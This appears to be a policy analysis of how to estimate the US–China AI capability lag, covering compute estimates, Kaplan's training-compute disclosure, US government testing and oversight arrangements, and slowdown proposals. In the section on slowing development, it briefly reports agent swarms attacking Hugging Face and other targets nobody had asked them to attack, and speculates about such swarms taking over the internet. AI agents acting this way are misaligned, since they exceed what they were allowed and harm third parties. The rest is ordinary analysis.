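An analyst could convert these ratios into months by asking how long ago the United States had as much computing power as China has now. The world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If American capacity grew at the same rate, a ratio of R corresponds to a lag of

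12 × ln R / ln 3.3 months.

A ratio of seven gives a lag of about 20 months, and a ratio of nine gives about 22. Capacity doubles every seven months, so an analyst who missed half of China's chips would overestimate the lag by seven months.

But released Chinese models trail American ones by only four to eight months, so this method overstates the gap roughly threefold. One reason is that no company trains a model on its country's whole stock of chips. Most chips are serving customers, running experiments or training other models. Chinese developers can also learn from published American research and train their models on the answers of American ones. The ratio may be a better guide to how quickly each country can improve. Parrack argues that more computing power lets a country run more experiments, and more AI researchers, in parallel.

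The computing power used to train a single model is not a reliable guide to its capability either. DeepSeek says it made R1 from V3 with about 5% more chip-hours, yet the score on AIME rose from 39% to 80%.

To estimate capability better from chip counts, an analyst needs to know how much capability a given amount of compute produces, and how quickly developers are learning to get more from it. Most of the data comes from American models, partly because they were usually the first to reach each new level of capability. The estimate therefore still relies on a comparison with American laboratories, which counting chips was supposed to avoid.

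### What Kaplan disclosed

In early December 2026, outsiders learned that public estimates of training compute, one of their main sources for this rate, had typically been too high for Claude models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

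In its account of the disclosure, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said many of the models used far less than 10^26 operations. Kaplan said better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever training a model with more than 10^26 operations. He still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

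Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, revised a guess about the computation used to train the Claude Opus 4 models in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Nesov explained how the earlier estimate could have been about four times too high. The old guess was 650 billion parameters in use and 120 tokens of training text for each, which comes to 3 × 10^26 operations. The new one is 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, or about 7 × 10^25. The errors multiply because a model with fewer parameters also needs less text at a fixed ratio. Nesov's estimate of the chips involved fell only by half, from 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because Nesov now also guesses that Anthropic used a slower number format.

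Nesov points out that McCandlish wrote "most", so the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26. The disclosure gives an upper limit for many Claude models but no figure for any one of them, and outsiders can't check the disclosure.

It also shows how little we can infer about training from spending. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, and 35% of peak speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $160 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). The run would be less than 2% of that quarter's spending, so its cost could double without noticeably changing the total.

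Kaplan's post also contained even rarer data, on unreleased models. 机器之心 reports that it showed three, from August, September and November. The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Anthropic's best released score rose by 4.7 points between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August, so the 6.9-point gap is roughly three months' progress at that pace. That fits the earlier estimate of one to five months for the American release delay, though the data cover only one company.

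### What a fourfold error does to a Chinese estimate

Suppose an analyst knows from chip records that a Chinese laboratory has enough chips for a training run of 7 × 10^25 operations, and believes that training Claude Opus 4.8 took 3 × 10^26. The laboratory seems to have less than a quarter of the computing power it needs to build a model as good as Opus.

The analyst then estimates how long better methods will take to make up the difference. If the computing needed for a given capability falls fourfold a year, the rate at which Amodei guessed training costs fall, the answer is about a year. But Amodei's figure also includes cheaper hardware. His former team estimated that algorithms alone reduce the computing needed by a factor of 1.68 a year, and at that rate a fourfold shortfall takes 32 months to disappear. If Opus really took 7 × 10^25, however, the laboratory already has enough computing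 power, and the predicted delay is entirely due to a wrong estimate of the computing used to train an American model.

This error makes China look weaker than it is. It would cancel out if analysts overestimated Chinese training compute by the same factor, because the ratio between the two countries would stay the same. Such an overestimate is unlikely for developers such as DeepSeek that publish the size of their models and the amount of training text, because analysts can estimate the compute of those models fairly well. Most of the error is therefore on the American side.

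Even with enough computing power, the laboratory might not be able to build the model. If Anthropic got its results from methods nobody else knows, a Chinese laboratory might still need 3 × 10^26 operations. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that more of the American lead comes from methods, and less from the size of training runs, than outsiders had thought, though it doesn't change any model's test scores. Methods can spread through papers, staff who change jobs and theft, which an analyst can't detect by counting chips.

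### When Chinese laboratories work differently

Even an accurate estimate of how much capability American developers get from their chips might be wrong for China. Using it assumes that Chinese developers get as much from theirs, which is a form of mirror-imaging.

Some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture of experts, the design DeepSeek used for V3, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. If Chinese companies train with less computing power than American ones, a rate of improvement measured on American models would overstate the Chinese companies' gains. Less mature software for Huawei's chips could have a similar effect by leaving the chips idle more of the time.

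Distillation has the opposite effect. A model trained on Claude's answers benefits from the computing power Anthropic used to train Claude, but the Chinese developer's total doesn't include it. Shortages may also push Chinese engineers to waste less, in which case an American rate would underestimate what they could do with their chips. Nobody outside the companies has good enough data to say which of these effects is larger, and the balance may be changing. Parekh describes how the US government and American laboratories acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time in November 2026.

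American rates also change. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models, before reinforcement learning, predict text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that their prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. General capability has sped up much less, according to 机器之心's summary of their analysis. Prediction error can also rank models in the wrong order. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on Anthropic's capability index, because o3 had much more reinforcement learning. An analyst who obtained a Chinese model's prediction error would therefore still not know how capable the finished model was.

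### Testing the weights instead

For a released Chinese model, analysts can avoid this chain by downloading the weights and testing the model. CAISI measured V4's cyber skills without needing to know how many chips DeepSeek owned. If a model turns out better than its training compute suggested, the estimate was wrong, and analysts can use the test result instead.

Some results are useful without an American comparison. A network defender can act on the news that K3 completed a long simulated attack once in ten attempts, without knowing what Anthropic has in-house. An American comparison is necessary only to measure China's lead or lag.

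A test of this kind can't cover a model that a Chinese company is withholding or hasn't built yet. For those, the analyst has to go back to counting chips and estimating how much capability each unit of compute produces. Tests of released Chinese models can improve that estimate. V3, V4 and Kimi K3 all have measured scores, and where the developer has also published the amount of training text, the analyst can calculate the rate for that model. A rate based on several such models would reflect Chinese methods, including any benefit from distillation, without relying on guesses about Claude. It would still be out of date as soon as a Chinese company found a better method and kept it private.

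Chip counts are more reliable for estimating how much AI China could use at once. An analyst can run K3 on a few chips, measure the tokens produced per second per chip, and multiply by the number of chips available in China. The result depends on a disputed chip count, but the analyst doesn't need to convert compute to capability or know anything about American models.

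## What the US government knows about its own labs

The US government could settle much of this by asking American companies when they first had a model as good as the latest Chinese release and how much computing power they used to train it. Since 2023, officials have set up several ways to learn what the companies are building, but mostly to find out whether new models are dangerous rather than how far ahead of China they are.

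Release dates are public, so an arrangement helps an analyst estimate the US release delay only if it reveals when a company first had a capability.

### What intelligence agencies may collect

The CIA and the NSA can't get that date by spying on American companies. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, still sets the basic rules. It protects "United States persons", which include companies incorporated in the United States unless a foreign government directs and controls them. Agencies may collect information about such a company only for certain purposes and under procedures the Attorney General has approved. The main one of these purposes is foreign intelligence, meaning information about foreign governments, organisations and people. The abilities of OpenAI's best unreleased model don't fit that definition, even if an analyst needs them to judge a Chinese model.

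Other laws also limit what intelligence agencies can learn about US labs. The CIA can't issue subpoenas, so it can't order a company to answer questions. The NSA can't target Americans under the law that lets it intercept foreigners' messages without individual warrants. Congress and the White House tightened these rules after Senate investigators found in the 1970s that the agencies had spied on American citizens, and few people would want to loosen them to get a better estimate of how many months separate US and Chinese AI.

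The agencies can still lawfully get data on US labs. They may collect information with a company's consent, as they did when OpenAI briefed them before releasing its first reasoning model. Another department can also collect the data under its own powers and pass it on, but it has to respect any promise of confidentiality it made. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Officials therefore have to agree with the companies in advance on who may see the data and what they may use it for.

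The table lists the main arrangements since 2023.

| Arrangement | Models covered | How early | Capabilities | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty, 2023 to January 2025 | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | During training or before it | Results of safety tests | Commerce Department |
| CAISI agreements, since 2024 | New models from five companies | Before release, with no public minimum | Cyber, misuse and other security risks | CAISI |
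| Order and framework, 2026 | Closed models that officials consider risky | Up to 30 days before partners get them | Mainly cyber | NSA and other offices |
| Accord, September 2026 | Frontier models from six companies | During training and use | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | The companies' own boards |
| Embedded evaluators, autumn 2026 | Models at Anthropic and OpenAI | During development, within agreed limits | Mainly safety | The public, after redactions |

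### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden created the reporting duty in an October 2023 executive order. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. A company that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to tell the government and report how it protected the weights and the results of its safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting these reports every quarter.

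This arrangement came closest to revealing when a delay began, because companies had to report a model before they finished it. The dates might have been rough. An analyst who knew only the quarter in which a company finished a model could be off by almost three months, and the whole US delay is probably only one to five months. Still, an analyst with two years of such reports could have worked out a typical delay.

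President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finished its rule. The reporting duty would have missed many of today's best models anyway. In 2023 the threshold was above the training compute of any known model, and officials presumably expected the frontier to cross it soon. But according to Kaplan, most Claude models released this year would have been exempt. A new reporting duty would need to depend on what a model can do, or on what its developer spends on research in total.

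### CAISI's testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024 with the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. The agreements covered research, testing and evaluation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI, Anthropic Sign Deals with US Govt for AI Research and Testing*. The institute could test major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, as officials worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reported that CAISI could evaluate these companies' models before deployment and research their capabilities. The tests focus on cyber, misuse and wider national security risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with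 US government* (2026).

CAISI is the obvious place to measure the internal lag, because it also tests the Chinese models. It could run the tests it used for DeepSeek's V4 on an unreleased American model and plot both results on the same chart. Suppose CAISI had received GPT-5 three weeks before its release. V4's lag of about eight months would become nearly nine, not counting any correction for how long DeepSeek held V4 unreleased. But unless OpenAI told it more, CAISI would know only when GPT-5 arrived for testing, and the company could have been using the model internally for months by then.

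CAISI is also poorly equipped for the job. It has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At its recent rate, Anthropic spends $10 million on computing and infrastructure in a little over two hours. One CAISI director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned within months.

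By August CAISI had stopped publishing its reports, and members of Congress were asking why. The center has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften findings the industry dislikes, while others hope the connection will bring the center more money.

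The Pentagon has been in court with Anthropic over whether it can declare the company a supply-chain risk, and Claims Journal (2026) wrote in May that the dispute might complicate any agreement between Anthropic and the Commerce Department. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports in September that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. If those reports are right, CAISI has lost an independent check on its own results.

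### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, published in the *Federal Register* as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In section 3, he gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to do two things in consultation with other offices.

The first was to develop a classified process for testing AI models' advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The second was to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model under development would be covered, give the government access to covered models, and help choose "trusted partners" who would get early access to those models. Trump ruled out using the section to create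 a mandatory licence for new models.

The order would give the NSA, which also collects foreign intelligence, test results on unreleased American models. When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, the NSA can run the same secret tests on it. For cyber, one agency could then have the red and blue data that the 1973 committee had to gather from several departments. The NSA would learn much less about the models' mathematical or general ability.

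Under the order, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners", which may be long before the public gets it. The order came too late to apply to Mythos, but that model's dates illustrate the difference. If the 30 days had been counted back from 7 April, when partners heard of the model, the government could have seen it from 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff did. If Anthropic had skipped the partners and released it only to the public, on 9 June, government access could have begun on 10 May, after 75 days of internal use.

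In either case the government sees only the last part of the delay. If a company provides a model 30 days before release, the government learns that the delay was at least 30 days, which an analyst could have guessed. The order allows at most 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), and a 90-day window would have covered more than half of the plausible range for the US delay.

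The clause doesn't help if a company has no plan to release a model. Anthropic's pause on new releases could therefore leave no date from which to count the government's access. A developer could ask whether an unreleased model would be covered, but it isn't required to.

The government also may not be free to use what it learns, because access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure. If a company allows the NSA to use the results only for cyber defence, the agency's China analysts might never see them.

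### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by early August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies that met officials at the White House agreed to the proposed arrangement. The public can't read the framework, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) said that only participating companies would get the details.

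Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the meetings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models. Officials from several offices take part in the review, and the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who has used them.

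Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That makes sense for a safety review, since testing an unfinished model might miss a danger in the final one. But it is the wrong choice for estimating the delay, which requires knowing how good the earlier versions were and when they existed.

Secrecy about the framework may also leave gaps in coverage. Semafor reported that companies that officials didn't brief may stay out because they know too little about it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes how the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for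 them.

Some critics doubt that the framework is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models in June. Two weeks later, OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, released the model only to a small group of partners. Officials cleared a broad release on 8 July. The think tank leans Democratic, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute made a similar complaint to Semafor, calling the emerging system "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's.

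If the critics are right, the government probably gets more information than it would under a truly voluntary arrangement. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cites company sources who said they were cooperating partly to avoid more draconian steps. But a company that fears losing control of a release has a reason to show the government its strongest model late, or not at all.

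### The accord and the outside evaluators

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. Trump said it would include internal and external reviews, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

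1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

A company that follows the accord will have a dated record of what its models could do during training, which is what an analyst needs. But the reports go to the board, not the government. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance.

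Evaluators who work inside the companies may already know the dates. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. It compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

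METR's staff are only partly comparable to bank examiners, who report to a government regulator. METR's staff don't work for an intelligence agency, and companies would probably stop admitting them if they secretly passed information to one. But they could publish a release delay if the companies agreed. A statement that Anthropic's best internal model had reached a certain score four months before release would help analysts without revealing how Anthropic built the model.

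An analyst can already learn more about the delay from Kaplan's dated scores for three unreleased Anthropic models than from what any of the government arrangements is known to have produced.

### Figures from interested companies

A company can also tell the government how far ahead it is. The American executive who spoke to the House Select Committee in 2025 said that some colleagues claimed a lead of 18 months, but that the real lead was closer to three months. Those figures are 15 months apart, while the range that public evidence allows for early 2026, three to 13 months, spans only 10.

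Public dates make an 18-month lead look doubtful, at least for reasoning models. It would mean that an American company had a model as good as R1 by July 2023, before the earliest reports of Q*, the forerunner of o1. A three-month lead seems a little short but is much easier to believe.

The executive and the colleagues may all have been honest, because one person might count from the first successful experiment and another from the finished product. For Mythos, the delay is three and a half months counting from the first version that staff used, and two months counting from the system card. A company that wants its lead to look large can truthfully count from the earlier date.

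Asking more companies wouldn't necessarily help, because averaging their answers reduces independent errors but not shared ones. If five companies all wanted tighter export controls and understated their lead by two months, the average would also be two months too low. Their interests differ in some ways, but a company may also play down its newest model to avoid a government review. Under the June order, a model that scores just below the NSA's threshold escapes designation, which gives developers a reason to score slightly lower. Classified questions make this harder to do deliberately, but the NSA may share its assessments with developers.

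Officials also have an interest in how large the gap between US and Chinese AI appears. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). An official who wants faster development could use a small gap to argue for urgency, while one who wants to show that government policy is working could prefer a large gap.

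### How independent tests could help

Testers could measure the delay without relying on a company's own estimate. Developers usually save copies of a model at several stages of training, and these copies have dates. The tests might work like this:

1. CAISI or another tester chooses a fixed set of private tests covering more than cyber.
2. It runs them on the best released Chinese model.
3. At each American company, it runs them on dated copies of unreleased and recently released models, and finds the earliest that does as well as the Chinese one.
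4. It passes only the date and the score to the analysts.

Suppose a Chinese company releases a model on 1 July, and the first American model of equal ability came out on 1 March. The public lag is four months. Suppose also that tests of the saved copies show that one American company had reached that level by 10 December. The US delay was then about 2.7 months, and the internal lag is about 6.7 months, minus however long the Chinese company held its own model before release. The method doesn't require knowing how any of the models work.

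A company could still withhold its best copy. To check for this, testers could compare the copies they receive with records of the company's large training runs, which are harder to hide from someone working in the building. Developers also improve a model a good deal after the first phase of training, so an early copy may test badly even though the company could have made it useful within weeks. The testers would have to decide whether to count such a copy and use the same rule for every company.

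CAISI would also need enough staff to finish mandatory pre-release evaluations on time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposal to require these evaluations, warned that a developer could launch its model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute counted roughly five frontier labs and suggested that with so few, government evaluations might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. CAISI's whole budget, which also has to cover testing Chinese models, comes to $2 million a year for each of the five labs.

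Testers need to be independent of the White House as well as the companies. In *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, Richards and Arrington (2026) argue for independent oversight now that officials treat advanced AI as a strategic asset. One simple protection would be for two bodies to run the tests separately and give both sets of results to Congress's intelligence committees.

### The risk of theft

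A government file on unreleased models would be an attractive target for spies. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies hadn't kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). The government has a poor record of protecting sensitive data. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management.

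Collecting the companies' data in one place can make it far more likely that all of it is stolen, even if the central file is better guarded. Suppose that spies have a 10% chance each year of stealing such records from any one of five companies. If the thefts are independent, the chance of getting all five sets in a year is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. If the government keeps all five sets together and has only a 2% chance of losing them, that chance rises to one in 50. These numbers are invented, and assuming independence overstates the gap, since a method that works against one company may work against the next.

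The harm from a stolen file depends on what it contains. A Chinese company could run a model at once if it had the weights, and might catch up within months if it had a description of the training method. A list of scores and dates would be much less useful, but Chinese planners would still learn from it which company to target and whether a line of research was worth pursuing. They could also learn of an American lead in hacking before they saw it used.

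An estimate of the US delay needs only the scores and dates. Testers can work at the companies and leave the weights there, which adds little danger because the companies already hold these models and spies already want them. Analysts could receive a single typical delay for the whole country, with no company named. The June order goes much further by giving the government access to the models themselves. A cyber review may need that access, but estimating the delay doesn't justify it.

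### Proposals for a joint assessment office

Someone would still have to combine the American results with what the agencies know about China. Tim Fist proposed a team at the National Institute of Standards and Technology for this. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, which would bring people from several agencies together so that they could see one another's information. The National Counterterrorism Center, set up in 2004, does this with foreign and domestic reports on terrorism. It shows that analysts can lawfully work with both kinds of data, as long as there are legal rules on who may see what. But an AI center focused on threats might pay little attention to a Chinese model that was strong in mathematics and weak in hacking, even though that model would matter to an estimate of the overall lag.

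The proposed Office of Global Competition Analysis is the closest Congress has come to a permanent body for net assessment. Senators Michael Bennet, Todd Young and Mark Warner proposed it in the Global Technology Leadership Act of June 2023. Its staff would have used intelligence and commercial data to compare American progress in important technologies, including AI, with that of rivals such as China. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Trump's June 2026 order doesn't mention such an office. Reviving the bill would give analysts a place to combine the data, but they would still depend on the companies, or on a new reporting duty, for information about unreleased models.

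On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Its leaders include some of the officials a net assessment would need. The four are Clayton, the Pentagon's research chief Emil Michael, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the director of the Office of Personnel Management. Clayton oversees the agencies that collect data on China, and Michael's department includes the NSA, which decides which American models are covered. None of the leaders is from the Commerce Department, which tests both countries' models. Trump didn't say what powers the Force would have, and its stated task of keeping America in the lead doesn't include measuring that lead.

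## Which decisions depend on the gap

Public evidence is consistent with an internal lag of 3 to 13 months. Narrowing that range is worth a government's effort only if the government would act differently at 3 months than at 13, which is true for some policies but not others.

### Chip export controls

The size of the gap does not settle the debate over export controls. Critics took the small gap between R1 and American models as a sign that the controls had failed, while Amodei thought DeepSeek's progress made them "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". Similarly, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported on 16 July, the day Moonshot launched Kimi K3, that Anthropic wanted tighter controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap quickly through distillation. Both sides could also use a large gap, since supporters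 could say that the controls were working and opponents could say that the United States was far enough ahead to sell more chips.

The two sides disagree about how far behind China would be without export controls, which no benchmark measures. Suppose the lag is six months. If Chinese companies with free access to Nvidia's chips would have been only two months behind, the controls have lengthened the US lead by four months. If they would have been seven months behind, because the shortage led their engineers to waste less, the controls have shortened the lead by one month. Adding three months for unreleased American models raises all three lags equally, so the gain is still four months and the loss is still one.

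Anthropic's policy paper on 2028 predicts a large gain for the United States if Washington closes the loopholes in chip exports and cloud access and cracks down on distillation. The Decoder reports that this would give the country a lead of 12 to 24 months. The forecast may be hard to test, because the new rule on overseas data centres and the crackdown on distillation came at about the same time, and Anthropic has since paused its releases. If the public lag changes in 2027, any of the three could be the reason. An analyst who knew when Anthropic's unreleased models first worked could at least rule out the pause as the cause.

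Many supporters of controls care more about computing power than about the lag, and someone who thinks chips decide the contest will want controls whether the lag is three months or 13. At the hearing where Yusuf Mahmood put the gap at about seven months, Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, called compute the single most important input to winning, according to AEI. On spending, Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies plan to spend in one year, an average per company of about nine times Alibaba's annual rate.

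### Slowing American development

The size of the lead matters much more to anyone who wants American companies to slow down. Amodei argued for a slowdown in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by a swarm of OpenAI agents that had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time to make their models safer.

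*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that Amodei also thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects.

In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed spending some of it on a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) by about four months. Suppose American companies have to wait and Chinese companies don't:

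- If the United States starts nine months ahead, it still leads by 9 − 4 = 5 months, and the wait looks safe.
- If it starts three months ahead, the result is 3 − 4 = −1, and China gets there a month earlier.

Released models may not show which of these cases applies. If China trails by one month in public releases but by somewhere between three and seven months internally, the same wait could leave China one month ahead or the United States three months ahead. An official could tell which only from the companies' internal dates.

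The subtraction assumes that Chinese developers keep their usual pace, although they learn partly from American models. If they made only two thirds of their usual progress during those four months, they would gain about 2.7 months, leaving about 0.3 months of a three-month lead.

Some people don't need a precise figure for the US lead, because the slowdown they want is very short or very long. Abu Baker (2026), in the LessWrong thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that American companies could slow down for a month without risking the lead, and that holds even if the lead is only three months. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, as explained in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. A lead of three or even nine months would be far too short to cover that. Lifland wants the United States to pause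 AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a deal with China.

Amodei's extra year or two doesn't fit within the US lead either. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In October, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the lead at about six months (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026). By Amodei's rule, the United States could take the extra year or two only if it lengthened its lead or China slowed down as well.

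*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills on chip exports that Amodei supports. He also wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety, but supporting the bills may get in the way of that. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down.

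A longer US lead may also be less safe than it looks. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the US advantage became lasting.

### What a slowdown costs

Amodei announced in the November essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he was prepared to extend it. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities.

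Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland disagrees. The AI Futures Project's model of AI progress suggests that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The table compares the model's estimate with those for the waiting periods, which assume that companies keep to the waits throughout the period of rapid progress.

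| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The superintelligence figures come from Gould and Bostock, who also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures don't independently confirm Lifland's. In that model, a waiting period has a larger effect than a one-off training delay because it slows the use of AI to improve AI. Even so, researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

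Losing six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead, while losing three days would use up about 3%. These two estimates of the time lost differ at least 14-fold, whereas the highest and lowest estimates of the internal lag differ about fourfold. An official deciding whether the country can accept such a delay should therefore worry more about how much time it would lose than about the exact lead. The country might even lose no time, because OpenAI and Google can keep advancing the American frontier while Anthropic waits.

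Parrack thinks that measuring the gap in months understates how much delay the United States can tolerate. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. At that rate, an American lab that had fallen a month behind would catch up in just over a month. But the United States has had far more computing power since 2023, and its lead in months has not grown.

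Parrack also warns that the lead is illusory if China can steal model weights or research secrets. A theft could erase a nine-month lead as easily as a three-month one. Anthropic says it is using the six weeks partly to improve security.

### Warning time for cyber defence

People who defend computer networks can use the gap to forecast threats. When a model inside a US lab shows a dangerous hacking ability, they can add the gap to that date to estimate roughly when a Chinese open-weight model will have the same ability. Anyone will then be able to download that model, and even its developer won't be able to recall the copies.

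Suppose an American company reaches such an ability on 1 January and releases it on 1 May. UK AISI's estimate of a four- to seven-month lag in cyber puts an open-weight version between 1 September and 1 December. Officials who hear about the ability in January have eight to 11 months to prepare, four more than those who first see it in May, because the company held the model back for four months. But nobody knows the release date in January, so officials at that point must work from the internal lag, which is less certain.

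Claude Mythos Preview is a real example, at least for general ability. scaling01 estimated its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at 161. In Abu Baker's thread, StanislavKrym points out that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scores 162. If these scores are comparable, a Chinese model matched Mythos that day. The table shows how much warning different people had.

| How someone learned of the capability | Date in 2026 | Warning before K3.1 Pro |
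|---|---|---|
| Working at Anthropic | 24 February | 241 days |
| Reading the Mythos system card | 7 April | 199 days |
| Trying Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 136 days |

A hospital that needed six months to replace its vulnerable equipment would have had time if it started after reading the system card, but not if it waited for Fable 5.

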